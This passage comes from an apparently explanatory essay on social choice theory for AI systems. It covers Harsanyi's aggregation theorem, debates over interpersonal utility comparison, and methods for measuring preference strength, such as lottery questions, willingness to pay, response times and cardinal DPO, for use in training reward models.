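$$W = \bar{u} + g(u_1-\bar{u},\dots,u_n-\bar{u})$$

Here ū is the average utility and g is a function of how far each person's utility is from the average. Doubling all these distances must double g, and W must rise when everyone's utility does. One such rule is a weighted mixture of the average and the minimum. If the minimum has weight γ, x scores 5.5 − 3.5γ and y scores 4.5 − 0.5γ, so y ranks higher when γ exceeds one third.

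Roberts nevertheless considers full comparability restrictive. Suppose a rule ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally, as the mixture does when γ is one third, so that one person's loss of 2 exactly balances the other's gain of 4. Halving all utilities and adding 5 turns (8, 14) into (9, 12), while doubling them and subtracting 10 turns it into (6, 18). Both rescalings leave (10, 10) unchanged, and full comparability permits both, so the rule must rank all four pairs equally. It therefore can't represent the view that a gain twice the size of the loss justifies a small inequality but not a large one. It also can't distinguish a poor society from a rich one, because adding a constant to everyone's utility doesn't change the ranking. These limits don't trouble strict utilitarians or supporters of maximin, because their attitudes to inequality never depend on its extent.

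Weighing utility against other values is also difficult. Suppose x has a total utility of 11 and y has 9, but y respects a right that x violates, so a planner adds 3 points to y's total. Option y then wins 12 to 11. But if everyone's utilities are doubled, y loses 22 to 21 even with the bonus. Roberts proves that, under full comparability, facts other than utility can override utility entirely or affect how much weight each person gets, but they can't be traded off against everyone's utility. Dropping the Pareto condition does not remove this limit.

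Ratio-scale comparability allows more. Blackorby and Bossert report that, with at least three people, the rules that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability add up powers of utility. If no utility is negative, they rank options by

$$W = \sum_i u_i^{\,r}, \qquad r>0$$

Negative utilities get a similar formula with a separate weight. If r is below 1, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. With r = 1/2, for example, (10, 10) is as good as (8, 12.2) and (6, 15.0). A loss of 2 to one person requires a gain of about 2.2 to the other, but a loss of 4 requires about 5, so this rule does become stricter as inequality grows. For Ann and Ben, x is better with r = 1/2 and y is better with r = 0.1. The utilities don't determine r, so even with richer comparisons the planner must make a further value judgment to choose it.

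Hall and colleagues apply the theory to automated control of an electricity grid that can't accept all the power its solar producers generate. The operator has to decide whose output to cut, and the policy depends on which comparisons between producers can be justified. If the operator knows that losing a unit of output harms every producer equally, unit comparability supports minimizing the total loss. If the operator can only tell who suffers more, level comparability supports protecting the producer who suffers most. If the harm differs between producers in unknown ways, Hall and colleagues recommend the Nash product, with a complete shutdown as its reference option.

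### Rough comparisons

Planners often know something about how one person's gains compare with another's without knowing the exact rate. Sen's *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) developed a range of cases between no comparability and full comparability. Roberts cites Sen's example of Emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. One can accept this without being able to compare Nero's gain with any single Roman's loss.

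Sen considers every exchange rate between people's utilities that seems reasonable, and ranks one option above another only if it has the higher total at all of them. Suppose one unit of Ben's utility is worth k units of Ann's, and that choosing x over y gains Ann 5 units of her utility and loses Ben 3 of his. Then x has the higher total when 5 exceeds 3k, or when k is below about 1.67. So x ranks above y if the planner is confident that k lies between 2/3 and 3/2, but the two remain unranked if k could be anywhere between 1/2 and 2.

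Even then, the planner may be able to identify the best option. Suppose a third option, z, gives Ann 8 and Ben 4.5. It beats x whenever k is above 0.4 and beats y whenever k is below 8. So z is best at every rate between 1/2 and 2, although x and y are still unranked against each other.

Rough bounds would also settle the earlier case of the two populations with identical rankings. In each population, one half has three times as much at stake as the other, so the option it prefers has the higher total unless a unit of the other half's utility is worth at least three times as much as one of its own. An AI that could measure each person's strength of preference and knew the exchange rate to within a factor of two would therefore choose correctly for both populations.

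The method leaves some pairs unranked, which is a problem if a system has to act. Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible exchange rates and choosing the option with the highest expected total. A more cautious planner could rank two options only when most of the probability favors one of them. A planner who knows only people's rankings might assume that each step down a person's list lowers that person's utility by the same amount on average. This assumption leads to the Borda count, which Roberts interprets as a utilitarian's best guess with very little information.

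### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found another argument for adding up utilities, based on choices under risk. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The social preferences among lotteries satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (*Pareto indifference*).

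Harsanyi's theorem is that the social utility function v must then be a weighted sum of the individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities v_i, plus a constant:

$$v = \sum_i a_i\,v_i + b$$

Under strong Pareto, one can choose positive weights. The theorem concerns a single profile, so it doesn't need unrestricted domain or independence.

A coin toss shows why the function must be a sum. Suppose Ann and Ben's numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and a fair coin decides between x and y. Ann's expected utility is 6.5 and Ben's is 3.5. Let s be an option that gives them these utilities for certain. Both people are indifferent between s and the coin toss, so society must be too, and the social utility of s must lie halfway between those of x and y. A weighted sum always has this property, but the minimum doesn't. The minimum is 2 for x and 4 for y, so the halfway point is 3, but the minimum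 for s is 3.5.

Real institutions may not meet the conditions exactly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition produce only small departures from a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Ben's utility scale and halving Ben's weight leaves the social ranking unchanged. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which can't guarantee equal weights unless the utility scales already have cardinal meaning. The theorem shows what form a social ranking should take, but a planner still has to compare people to obtain one.

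Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, fix the weights by combining Harsanyi's conditions with anonymity and a weaker form of independence. They borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. A planner who looked only at preferences between x and y might choose x, which four of the five children prefer. Adding hypothetical options in which one of the other children dies instead shows that one extra toy matters very little to each child compared with survival. The resulting rule is the range-normalized sum, taken over all conceivable options. It picks y here, but only because those options include something equally terrible for each child.

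### Is Harsanyi's sum really utilitarian?

Harsanyi believed the theorem justified utilitarianism. Sen objected that it shows only that the social ranking is linear in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent choices under risk and need not measure welfare. Suppose the numbers for Ann and Ben are amounts of welfare, and both people are cautious, with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities equal to the logarithms of these amounts. The sum of logarithms is 2.89 for x and 3.00 for y. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks y above x, although total welfare is higher in x.

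The economist John Weymark added that using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is only a convention. Other functions represent the same preferences equally well, and using them would make the social formula nonlinear. On this view, the additive form of Harsanyi's formula has no ethical significance.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would follow the utilitarian formula in practice while refusing to call it utilitarian. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives this reply a stronger basis. Sen's objection assumes that "well-being" already has a precise scale against which von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can be checked. Greaves argues that the word probably had no such scale before decision theory. Early utilitarians had not settled what makes one improvement in a person's life twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi gave the word a precise meaning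 and then showed that utilitarianism follows in that sense. Greaves accepts the separate objection that the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen within his own framework. They start with a classical utilitarian who measures welfare independently and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must also follow a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If the available options are varied enough, the two sums can produce the same ranking of riskless outcomes only if each person's welfare is a positive affine transformation of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. It follows that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must rank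 outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

In the logarithm example, this extension is impossible because no weighted sum of logarithms ranks all options by total welfare. Critics could therefore reject the assumption that the extension is always possible. Fleurbaey and Mongin respond that Harsanyi could not consistently reject this assumption, and that they know of no utilitarian who would. Their argument works best against people who already accept Harsanyi's conditions but deny that these have anything to do with utilitarianism. It doesn't show that cautious people are wrong about their own welfare.

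*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) compares Harsanyi's theorem with one based on direct judgments about strength of preference, and proves that where both hold, the utilities in the two theorems coincide. The paper concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms must be much stronger than it looks.

Critics have questioned two of the conditions. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that society's preferences need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose an indivisible good can go to Ann or to Ben, and both outcomes are equally good. The conditions then imply that a coin toss is no better than giving the good to Ann, though many people consider the toss fairer. Fleurbaey has challenged the Pareto condition under risk. Everyone may find a lottery attractive beforehand even though it is certain to leave some of them very badly off, and a planner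 who cares about the final distribution may have good reason to refuse it.

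## Can an AI learn how strongly a person prefers one thing to another?

The examples so far assigned utilities to people. A real system has to get these numbers from people who rarely think about their preferences as numbers, and it needs a measure of each person's strength of preference before it can compare one person with another. Economists and psychologists have several ways to measure this strength. Researchers in fields such as health and environmental policy have documented the errors of each method, and AI developers have begun to try some of them on chatbot responses.

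### Lottery questions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of utility also provides a way to measure it, which health economists call the standard gamble. The interviewer picks a best option A and a worst option C, and asks whether the person would rather have B for certain or a 50% chance of A and otherwise C. The interviewer then raises the chance of A if the person chose B, or lowers it if they chose the gamble, and asks again. The utility of B is the chance of A at which the person is indifferent between the two. Each answer halves the range that can contain this value, so five questions locate it to within about 3 percentage points.

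The procedure assumes that people treat an 80% chance as 80%, and many don't. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people typically give a probability p of a gain the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61}+(1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

A 1% chance then gets a weight of about 0.06, a 50% chance 0.42 and an 80% chance 0.61. Someone who is indifferent at 80% therefore values B at 0.61 on the scale from C to A, which makes the step from C to B about one and a half times as large as the step from B to A, not four times. The size of the distortion also varies between people, so an average curve only roughly corrects any one person's answers.

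In 1996, the decision theorists Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a way around this that compares lotteries with the same probabilities, so the weights cancel. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads and $20 on tails. A second toss pays only $10 on tails, and the person says how much it must pay on heads to be equally good. If the answer is $120, the interviewer repeats the question starting from $120, and the person might now say $145. Each increase makes up for the same $10 loss on tails, so the step from $100 to $120 is worth as much to this person as the step from $120 to $145. The interviewer must be able to vary the outcome smoothly, which isn't possible with two fixed chatbot responses. Each answer also feeds into the next question, so errors accumulate.

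Answers to lottery questions are not very stable either. In the 1970s, the health economist George Torrance asked people the same standard gamble questions a year apart, and the two sets of answers correlated at only about 0.5.

### Ratings

Rating is much quicker. A person gives each response a number from 1 to 10, or marks a preference as slight or clear. For ratings to express cardinal utility, the step from 2 to 3 must mean as much to the person as the step from 8 to 9, and nothing in the task ensures this. Ratings also depend on what else the person has recently seen, and someone who has already given a 10 can't give a better response a higher score.

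Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested whether labels of preference strength improve a reward model. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses and marked each preference as slight or clear. Their method ranks each annotator's comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in score. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the resulting model scored 0.6 percentage points higher than one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry method, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking comparisons by how many of their four annotators agreed raised the score by 3 points. But agreement measures how widely people share a preference, and everyone can share a preference that each of them holds only weakly.

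### Willingness to pay

An interviewer can measure the strength of a preference in money, a scale people already use, by asking for the most a person would pay to get one response instead of another. If each dollar is worth the same to the person however many they have already spent (economists call this quasi-linear utility), an answer of $5 indicates a preference five times as strong as an answer of $1. Whether a dollar is worth the same to different people is a separate question.

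People tend to overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical. James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies of this hypothetical bias in 2005 and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35, with some ratios far higher. In a 2020 analysis of consumer goods, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found an average overstatement of 21%. If a person overstated every amount by the same factor, it would do no harm, because the unit of a person's utility is arbitrary. The measurements go wrong if people overstate more for some kinds of improvement than for others, such as those that sound virtuous.

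Insensitivity to scope is harder to correct. In a study from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only a tenth more to save 100 times as many birds. If people value improvements to chatbot answers in the same way, a $5 improvement is not worth five $1 improvements, and adding up the amounts gives the wrong total. A labeler who prices many improvements in a row can at least try to keep the prices in proportion, unlike people in the bird study, who each saw only one number of birds.

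### Training a language model on willingness to pay

Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum used this method in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, after proving that choices between responses can't identify the best model. Suppose two candidate models differ on two prompts, and a person prefers Model 1's response to the first and Model 2's response to the second. The person might care more about the difference on the first prompt, which would make Model 1 better overall, or more about the difference on the second, which would make Model 2 better. They would make the same choices between responses in both cases, however many the developer collects, so a training method that uses only these choices must pick the wrong model in one of the cases.

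Their example compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while Model B's responses to the other two are each better by 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons even though Model A is far better overall.

The theorem would matter little in practice if training could improve every response at once. To test whether it could, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 prompts through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on recorded choices without a separate reward model. The model's fit to the choices improved on average but worsened on 27% of the prompts. Training therefore improved the fit on some prompts at the expense of others, without data on which prompts mattered more.

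Their remedy is to record a payment w for moving from response y to response y′ on prompt x, and to fit the reward r so that its differences match the payments:

$$\min_r \sum_i \bigl(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\bigr)^2$$

If utility is quasi-linear in money and the data cover every prompt and pair of responses, maximizing this reward always selects the most preferred model. The paper also derives a version of DPO that uses payments, called cardinal DPO.

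Five labelers, some of them undergraduates and others freelancers with experience of labeling, gave about 25,000 such judgments. The labelers reported that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer than choosing. In one example, a labeler valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 over a response that consisted of a spreadsheet error message. In another, the preferred explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than a less formal one. The researchers then compared training on choices with training on payments:

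| Test | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the model the labeler prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favors the preferred response on held-out prompts | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

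The first two rows come from a small experiment that tests the theory directly. Two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could price each difference and also say which model they preferred overall. The percentages for cases where the methods disagreed add up to more than 100 because labelers were indifferent in 12 of the 48 cases, and either pick then counted as correct. The experiment shows that people's payments for separate prompts are consistent with their overall judgments, as the method requires, but not that either reflects how much the differences would matter to someone using the chatbot.

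The other rows come from training a 7-billion-parameter model on the collected judgments. Payments barely changed how often the model favored the better response, but they shifted its successes toward the prompts that labelers valued most and away from style. The rise on Arena-Hard is large in relative terms, but both win rates are low, and the paper gives no margins of error for this part. In another test, a reward model replaced the human labelers and supplied exact strengths of preference. Cardinal DPO's average reward was then 50% higher than DPO's. This result is closer to an estimate of what strengths could add if people reported them perfectly.

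The payments in these experiments were all hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite Murphy and colleagues to argue that hypothetical and real payments are not very different, which is a generous reading of a median hypothetical-to-real ratio of 1.35 with a long tail. They also treat the model developer's preference as the single target and use the labelers as sources of information about it. On a small set of shared prompts, the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time. If they differ because they have different values, combining their answers is a social choice problem, which the paper sets aside.

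### Can choice frequencies replace direct questions?

Reward models already use the Bradley–Terry formula to infer numbers from people's choices, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that how consistently people choose something is a poor guide to its importance. Almost everyone will pick a response without an obvious spelling mistake over an otherwise identical one with the mistake, and almost everyone will also pick accurate health information over dangerous advice. Because the frequencies are nearly the same, the formula assigns both improvements about the same value.

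The formula is also least informative where preferences are strongest. A frequency of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points, and 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. Telling them apart takes hundreds of repetitions of the same comparison, and most datasets include each comparison only once.

Asking one person the same question many times doesn't reliably reveal the strength of a preference either. A patient may waver between two unfamiliar treatments even though the choice matters a great deal, yet pick the same slightly preferred toothpaste every time. Choice frequencies reveal strength only if the person's judgment is equally noisy for every pair of options, so that the chance of each choice depends only on the difference in utility. Economists call this the Fechnerian assumption. Without any assumption about the noise, frequencies may not even reveal which option the person prefers on average. Alós-Ferrer,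 Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time will tell*, prove that response times that meet a certain condition reveal which option the person prefers, whatever form the noise takes. With the Fechnerian assumption added, response times also allow precise predictions of how often the person will pick each option in choices that nobody has yet observed.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when they care more about the difference. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, makes this precise. A person weighing x against y accumulates evidence, starting from zero. The running total drifts at a speed v, which equals the difference in utility, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses x when the total reaches a threshold b, and y when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing x is

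$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}$$

so anyone who ignores the times is left with the Bradley–Terry formula. To use the times as well, let z be 1 if the person chooses x and −1 if they choose y, and let t be the time taken. The total at the moment of decision is bz, and its average must equal the speed multiplied by the average time. Therefore

$$v = b\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

Suppose b is 1. With a strength of 2, the person chooses x 98.2% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time on average. With a strength of 4, they choose x 99.97% of the time and take 0.25 units. Doubling the strength hardly changes the choices but cuts the time almost in half, so response times can help measure strong preferences that choice frequencies barely distinguish. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a version of this for reward models that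 are linear in their inputs. As the true preferences get stronger, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially, while the variance of their estimate from choices and times grows linearly.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, applied the idea to an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. They fitted a model to 100 of each person's choices and predicted 40 others. The average error rate was 6%, lower than for a model that used only the choices. Including response times also implied that people were more patient.

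Reading two chatbot responses may take far longer than deciding between them, so response times also depend on the length of the text and the speed of the reader. To account for this, Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within each annotator's work and grouped comparisons by length, but they still found that response times were not a useful signal of preference strength in the MultiPref dataset. They suggest that the extra forms annotators filled in may have obscured the relationship. In their simulations, where times did reflect strength, the method matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data. For now, the evidence that response times measure preference strength comes mainly from quick choices in laboratories.

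### What a second question reveals

A training dataset may contain only one choice from each anonymous annotator, which is too little to measure how strongly that person prefers one thing to another. Slightly richer questions can still reveal how preferences vary across the population if those preferences have a simple structure.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a list of numerical features φ and each person by a list of weights θ. The person's utility is the weighted sum θ·φ. The paper assumes that everyone's weight vector has length 1 and that the developer can construct pairs of responses that differ in any combination of features. The developer can then learn the average weights from one comparison by each of many people, and these averages are enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

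The assumptions keep this from contradicting the earlier example of two populations with identical choices but different best options. Because everyone's vector is assumed to have the same length, nobody can have weaker preferences overall, so a person who cares little about one feature must care more about others. Comparisons that trade features against each other then show how much the person cares about each feature relative to the others. The features also put all prompts on one scale, so they determine how to weigh one prompt against another, which ordinary choice data cannot do.

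Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person can't reveal which tastes occur together in the same person. Suppose half of a population likes formal, long responses and the other half likes casual, short ones. In a second population, half likes formal, short responses and the other half likes casual, long ones. If each person weighs style and length equally, any single question splits both populations evenly. But a formal, long response pleases half of the first population and displeases the other half, while everyone in the second is indifferent to it. Asking each person two questions reveals the difference, because in the first population the people who choose "formal" also choose "long". Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences. A single graded comparison per person, which records only whether a preference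 exceeds some fixed strength, is also enough for almost any choice of that strength.

This information matters to any rule that depends on how utility is distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first. One comparison per person may not be enough to tell which response is which.

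Asking people to pick the best of three options also helps. Suppose people split evenly between any two of three buses: two red ones run by different companies and a blue one. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, the blue bus wins a third of the three-way choices. If people don't care about the company, the red buses are practically the same option, and the blue bus wins half. Choices between two buses look the same in both cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that if utilities are normally distributed across the population, best-of-three choices are enough to recover the average utilities and how they vary together, up to a common scale. An AI can then use a person's known choices to estimate their preferences about other options.

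Response times can also help estimate the average strength of preference when each anonymous person makes only one choice. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weight each choice according to its speed and prove that the average converges to the population's true average strength of preference. The proof assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold b. A cautious person with a high threshold decides slowly, so the method would underestimate the strength of their preference. The researchers tested the method on 98 people's choices between money now and money later. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match with the average of the individual preferences, their estimate reached about 0.998, while an estimate from choices alone leveled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The gain was consistent but small, and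 the test compared only the relative importance of money and delay, so it couldn't check the overall strength of anyone's preferences.

### Language models as interviewers and predictors

A language model can interview far more people than humans could, and can then predict their answers to questions it never asked. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for two hours each. The researchers used each interview to build a simulation of the person, then compared it with the person's survey answers and behavior in experiments. The participants answered again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

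According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a later paper on AI copies of people, the simulations scored 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey. Simulations given only demographic information scored about 70%. These percentages are relative to people's own consistency. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers after two weeks and the simulation matches 68 of the original answers, the simulation scores 85%. This is a sensible measure because an AI can hardly be expected to predict a person's answers better than the person can repeat them.

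In other tests, models predict choices that involve trade-offs. Wang (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, had several models predict consumers' choices in surveys about energy. The best, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was right 77% of the time on average. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers learned a separate utility function for each participant. Among the 13 people who also explained their reasoning in words, a simple weighted sum predicted 82.3% of further choices. Language models that could use the explanations reached at most 79.2%, though a difference of three points among 13 people could be chance.

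Accuracy of this kind is little evidence that an AI has learned how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum's two preferences agree on every choice between responses, so an AI could predict all of those choices and still not know which model the person wants. The transplant study provides somewhat better evidence, because its weighted sum was most accurate when it predicted a large difference in utility, which suggests that the size of the difference carried some information. A more direct test would have the AI predict how much a person will pay, or which lotteries they consider equally good, and compare its errors with how much the person's own answers change between occasions.

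## What could put different people's utilities on one scale?

However well an AI measures the strength of Ann's preferences, it doesn't know whether she cares more than Ben does. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle this, because introspection gives each person access only to their own mind. Decades earlier, the economist William Stanley Jevons had argued that, for all we know, one mind is a thousand times more sensitive than another. If it is more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, its owner makes the same choices as a less sensitive person would, so the difference never shows.

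*Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a comment first published in 1938, retells the story of an official in India who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it couldn't be right, since a Brahmin was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this view, but knew of no observation that would refute it. He nevertheless called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". He thought political calculations should usually treat people as if they were equal, and that one can adopt this as an ethical principle without claiming to have measured anything.

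People compare one another's welfare all the time. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman start from a case that hardly anyone would dispute: Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and the difference was greater than the benefit a child gets from an extra scoop of ice cream. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) gives the example of a cook who makes chocolate crêpes instead of Marmite pâté because one guest finds Marmite revolting and the other will only mildly miss it.

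List reconciles this habit with Robbins's objection by separating two claims. Evidence *underdetermines* a comparison if incompatible answers fit the evidence equally well. The comparison is *indeterminate* if, in addition, there is no fact about which answer is right. To test the first claim, List imagines far better evidence than anyone has, including every facial expression, heartbeat and pattern of brain activity. If all of this evidence were identical for two people, they could have the same utilities, or one could be a "utility monster" who feels everything a thousand times more strongly. Both hypotheses fit the evidence. The second can be excluded only by further assuming that utility produces the same outward signs in everyone.

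*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons*, a reply to List, points out that evidence can be too weak to settle a comparison even when there is clearly a fact to be found. List argues that utilities can be compared even when the comparison is indeterminate. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that no evidence could show whether a speaker's word for a rabbit means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Translators choose "rabbit" anyway, because it is simpler and fits their conventions. In the same way, one can assume that people who show the same signs have the same utility, or stipulate that certain states count equally for everyone, such as severe deprivation at 0 and having plenty at 1. Any common scale needs an assumption like these, which data alone can't supply.

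### Imagining life as someone else

Harsanyi suggested that people compare lives by imagining themselves living them. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate the idea with Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. An extended preference ranks combinations of a person and a situation. For example, someone might prefer being Makena eating meat to being Laurence eating fish, where being each person includes having their tastes.

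Lottery questions then work as they do for ordinary preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between being Makena eating fish for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of being Laurence eating fish and a 30% chance of being Laurence eating meat. If Laurence's fish has a utility of 1 and his meat a utility of 0, Makena's fish has a utility of 0.7 on the same scale, based on that one person's preferences.

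Another person might answer differently, but Harsanyi argued that everyone's extended preferences must ultimately agree. He reasoned that genes and upbringing cause our tastes, so if the description of each life includes these causes, nothing remains that could make two people rank the lives differently. The philosopher John Broome objected that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In Broome's example, Olga values intellectual achievement more than high earnings, while Neil values high earnings more. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's. Her own upbringing causes this preference, and she keeps it even when Neil's upbringing is added to the description of the banker's life.

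If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, and *Aggregating extended preferences* shows that doing so raises a problem related to Arrow's theorem. A planner who wants interpersonal comparisons in order to escape Arrow's theorem must therefore deal with a version of it first. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence when combining extended preferences.

They also describe a trilemma for anyone who believes that a person's life goes better the more it satisfies that person's own preferences. Olga may think so little of banking that, if she had to be Neil, she would rather be Neil working as an academic. If her preference counts, the combined ranking can contradict Neil's own view of which life is better for him. Accepting only comparisons that leave room for such disagreement prevents this, but it makes a great many pairs of lives incomparable. The third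 option is to require that fully rational people's preferences match the facts about who is better off. But on this theory those facts are supposed to come from the preferences, so neither has an independent basis.

### Assuming that people are alike

Harsanyi also gave an argument that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. He argued that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, assuming a hidden difference between them is unjustified and bad scientific method. This is the same assumption as List's about outward signs, but Harsanyi adopts it as a rule of method.

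Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks the argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. Someone who reasons with probabilities can think it quite possible that two such people feel the same and still assign some probability to their feeling differently. People do differ in how they perceive things. For example, coriander leaves taste soapy to a minority of people, which researchers have linked to a variant near a gene for a smell receptor. Harsanyi accepted that real people usually differ in their preferences and reactions too, and that policymakers therefore often have to guess.

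Pearce also doubts that full knowledge would be enough. If a future program let us experience exactly what it is like to be Jane or her dog Spot, we might find that Jane never gets as excited as Spot does before dinner, and that Spot never feels what Jane feels when she listens to Bach. Two observers who knew all this might still disagree about whether Jane or Spot is better off. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, allows for such cases with an incomplete ordering of mental and physical states, which leaves some pairs unranked.

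An older proposal, which goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, treats the smallest difference a person can notice as one unit of utility. Pearce gives a counterexample in which John and Jake both like ice cream. John can distinguish amounts that differ by a fortieth of an ounce, and Jake amounts that differ by an eightieth, so the proposal values an extra ounce at 40 units for John and 80 for Jake. But Jake may simply have a finer palate, and may care less about ice cream than John does.

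### Equal range and equal variance

Statistical methods avoid psychology and instead rescale each person's utilities until some feature of the numbers is the same for everyone. The range-normalized sum sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, on the premise that the difference between them matters equally to everyone. List reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that this is right if utility means only how fully someone's preferences are satisfied, since nobody can do better than getting their first choice. But Hausman denied that utility in this sense is what utilitarians should care about. Someone with severe depression may find the best available option hardly better than the worst, and the method would still count the difference as a full point.

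The result also depends on which options set the ends of the scale. The version from Peitler and Schlag described earlier uses all possible options and relaxes independence. They prove that a planner can instead keep independence and use only the available options by relaxing Arrow's implicit assumption that the ranking of two options stays the same when other options become unavailable. Suppose a chatbot's answer can affect Ann by at most a hundredth of the gap between the best and worst lives open to her, and Ben by at most a tenth of his. Their stakes are equal if the available answers set the ends of the scale, but Ben's is ten times as large as Ann's if all possible lives do. The wider range fits the Pell Grant case much better, but a developer would have to find out how good and bad each user's life could be.

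Another method divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around their average:

$$\tilde u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here μ is the average of person i's utilities over all the options and σ is their standard deviation. Everyone's utilities then have a variance of 1. Whitfill and Slocum similarly divided each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation.

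The two methods can pick different winners. Suppose there are 19 people and three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of ten people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value to each of nine people | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total with equal ranges | 10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Total after dividing by standard deviation | 21.2 | 22.0 | 11.0 |

The last row leaves out the averages, which shift all three totals equally. Everyone's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so giving everyone the same range changes nothing, and the larger group's choice, A, wins. The standard deviation is 0.47 for each of the ten people and 0.41 for each of the nine, who rate one option between their best and worst. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives each of the nine about 15% more weight, which is enough to make B win.

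Dividing by the standard deviation, unlike giving everyone the same range, makes the result depend on duplicates. Adding an exact copy of B to the list changes the standard deviations to 0.433 and 0.415, and A now beats B by 23.1 to 21.7. This is a serious defect for an AI that can phrase one answer in dozens of ways, unless the developer first decides how much each kind of answer should count toward the average and the standard deviation.

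### Welfare or equal say?

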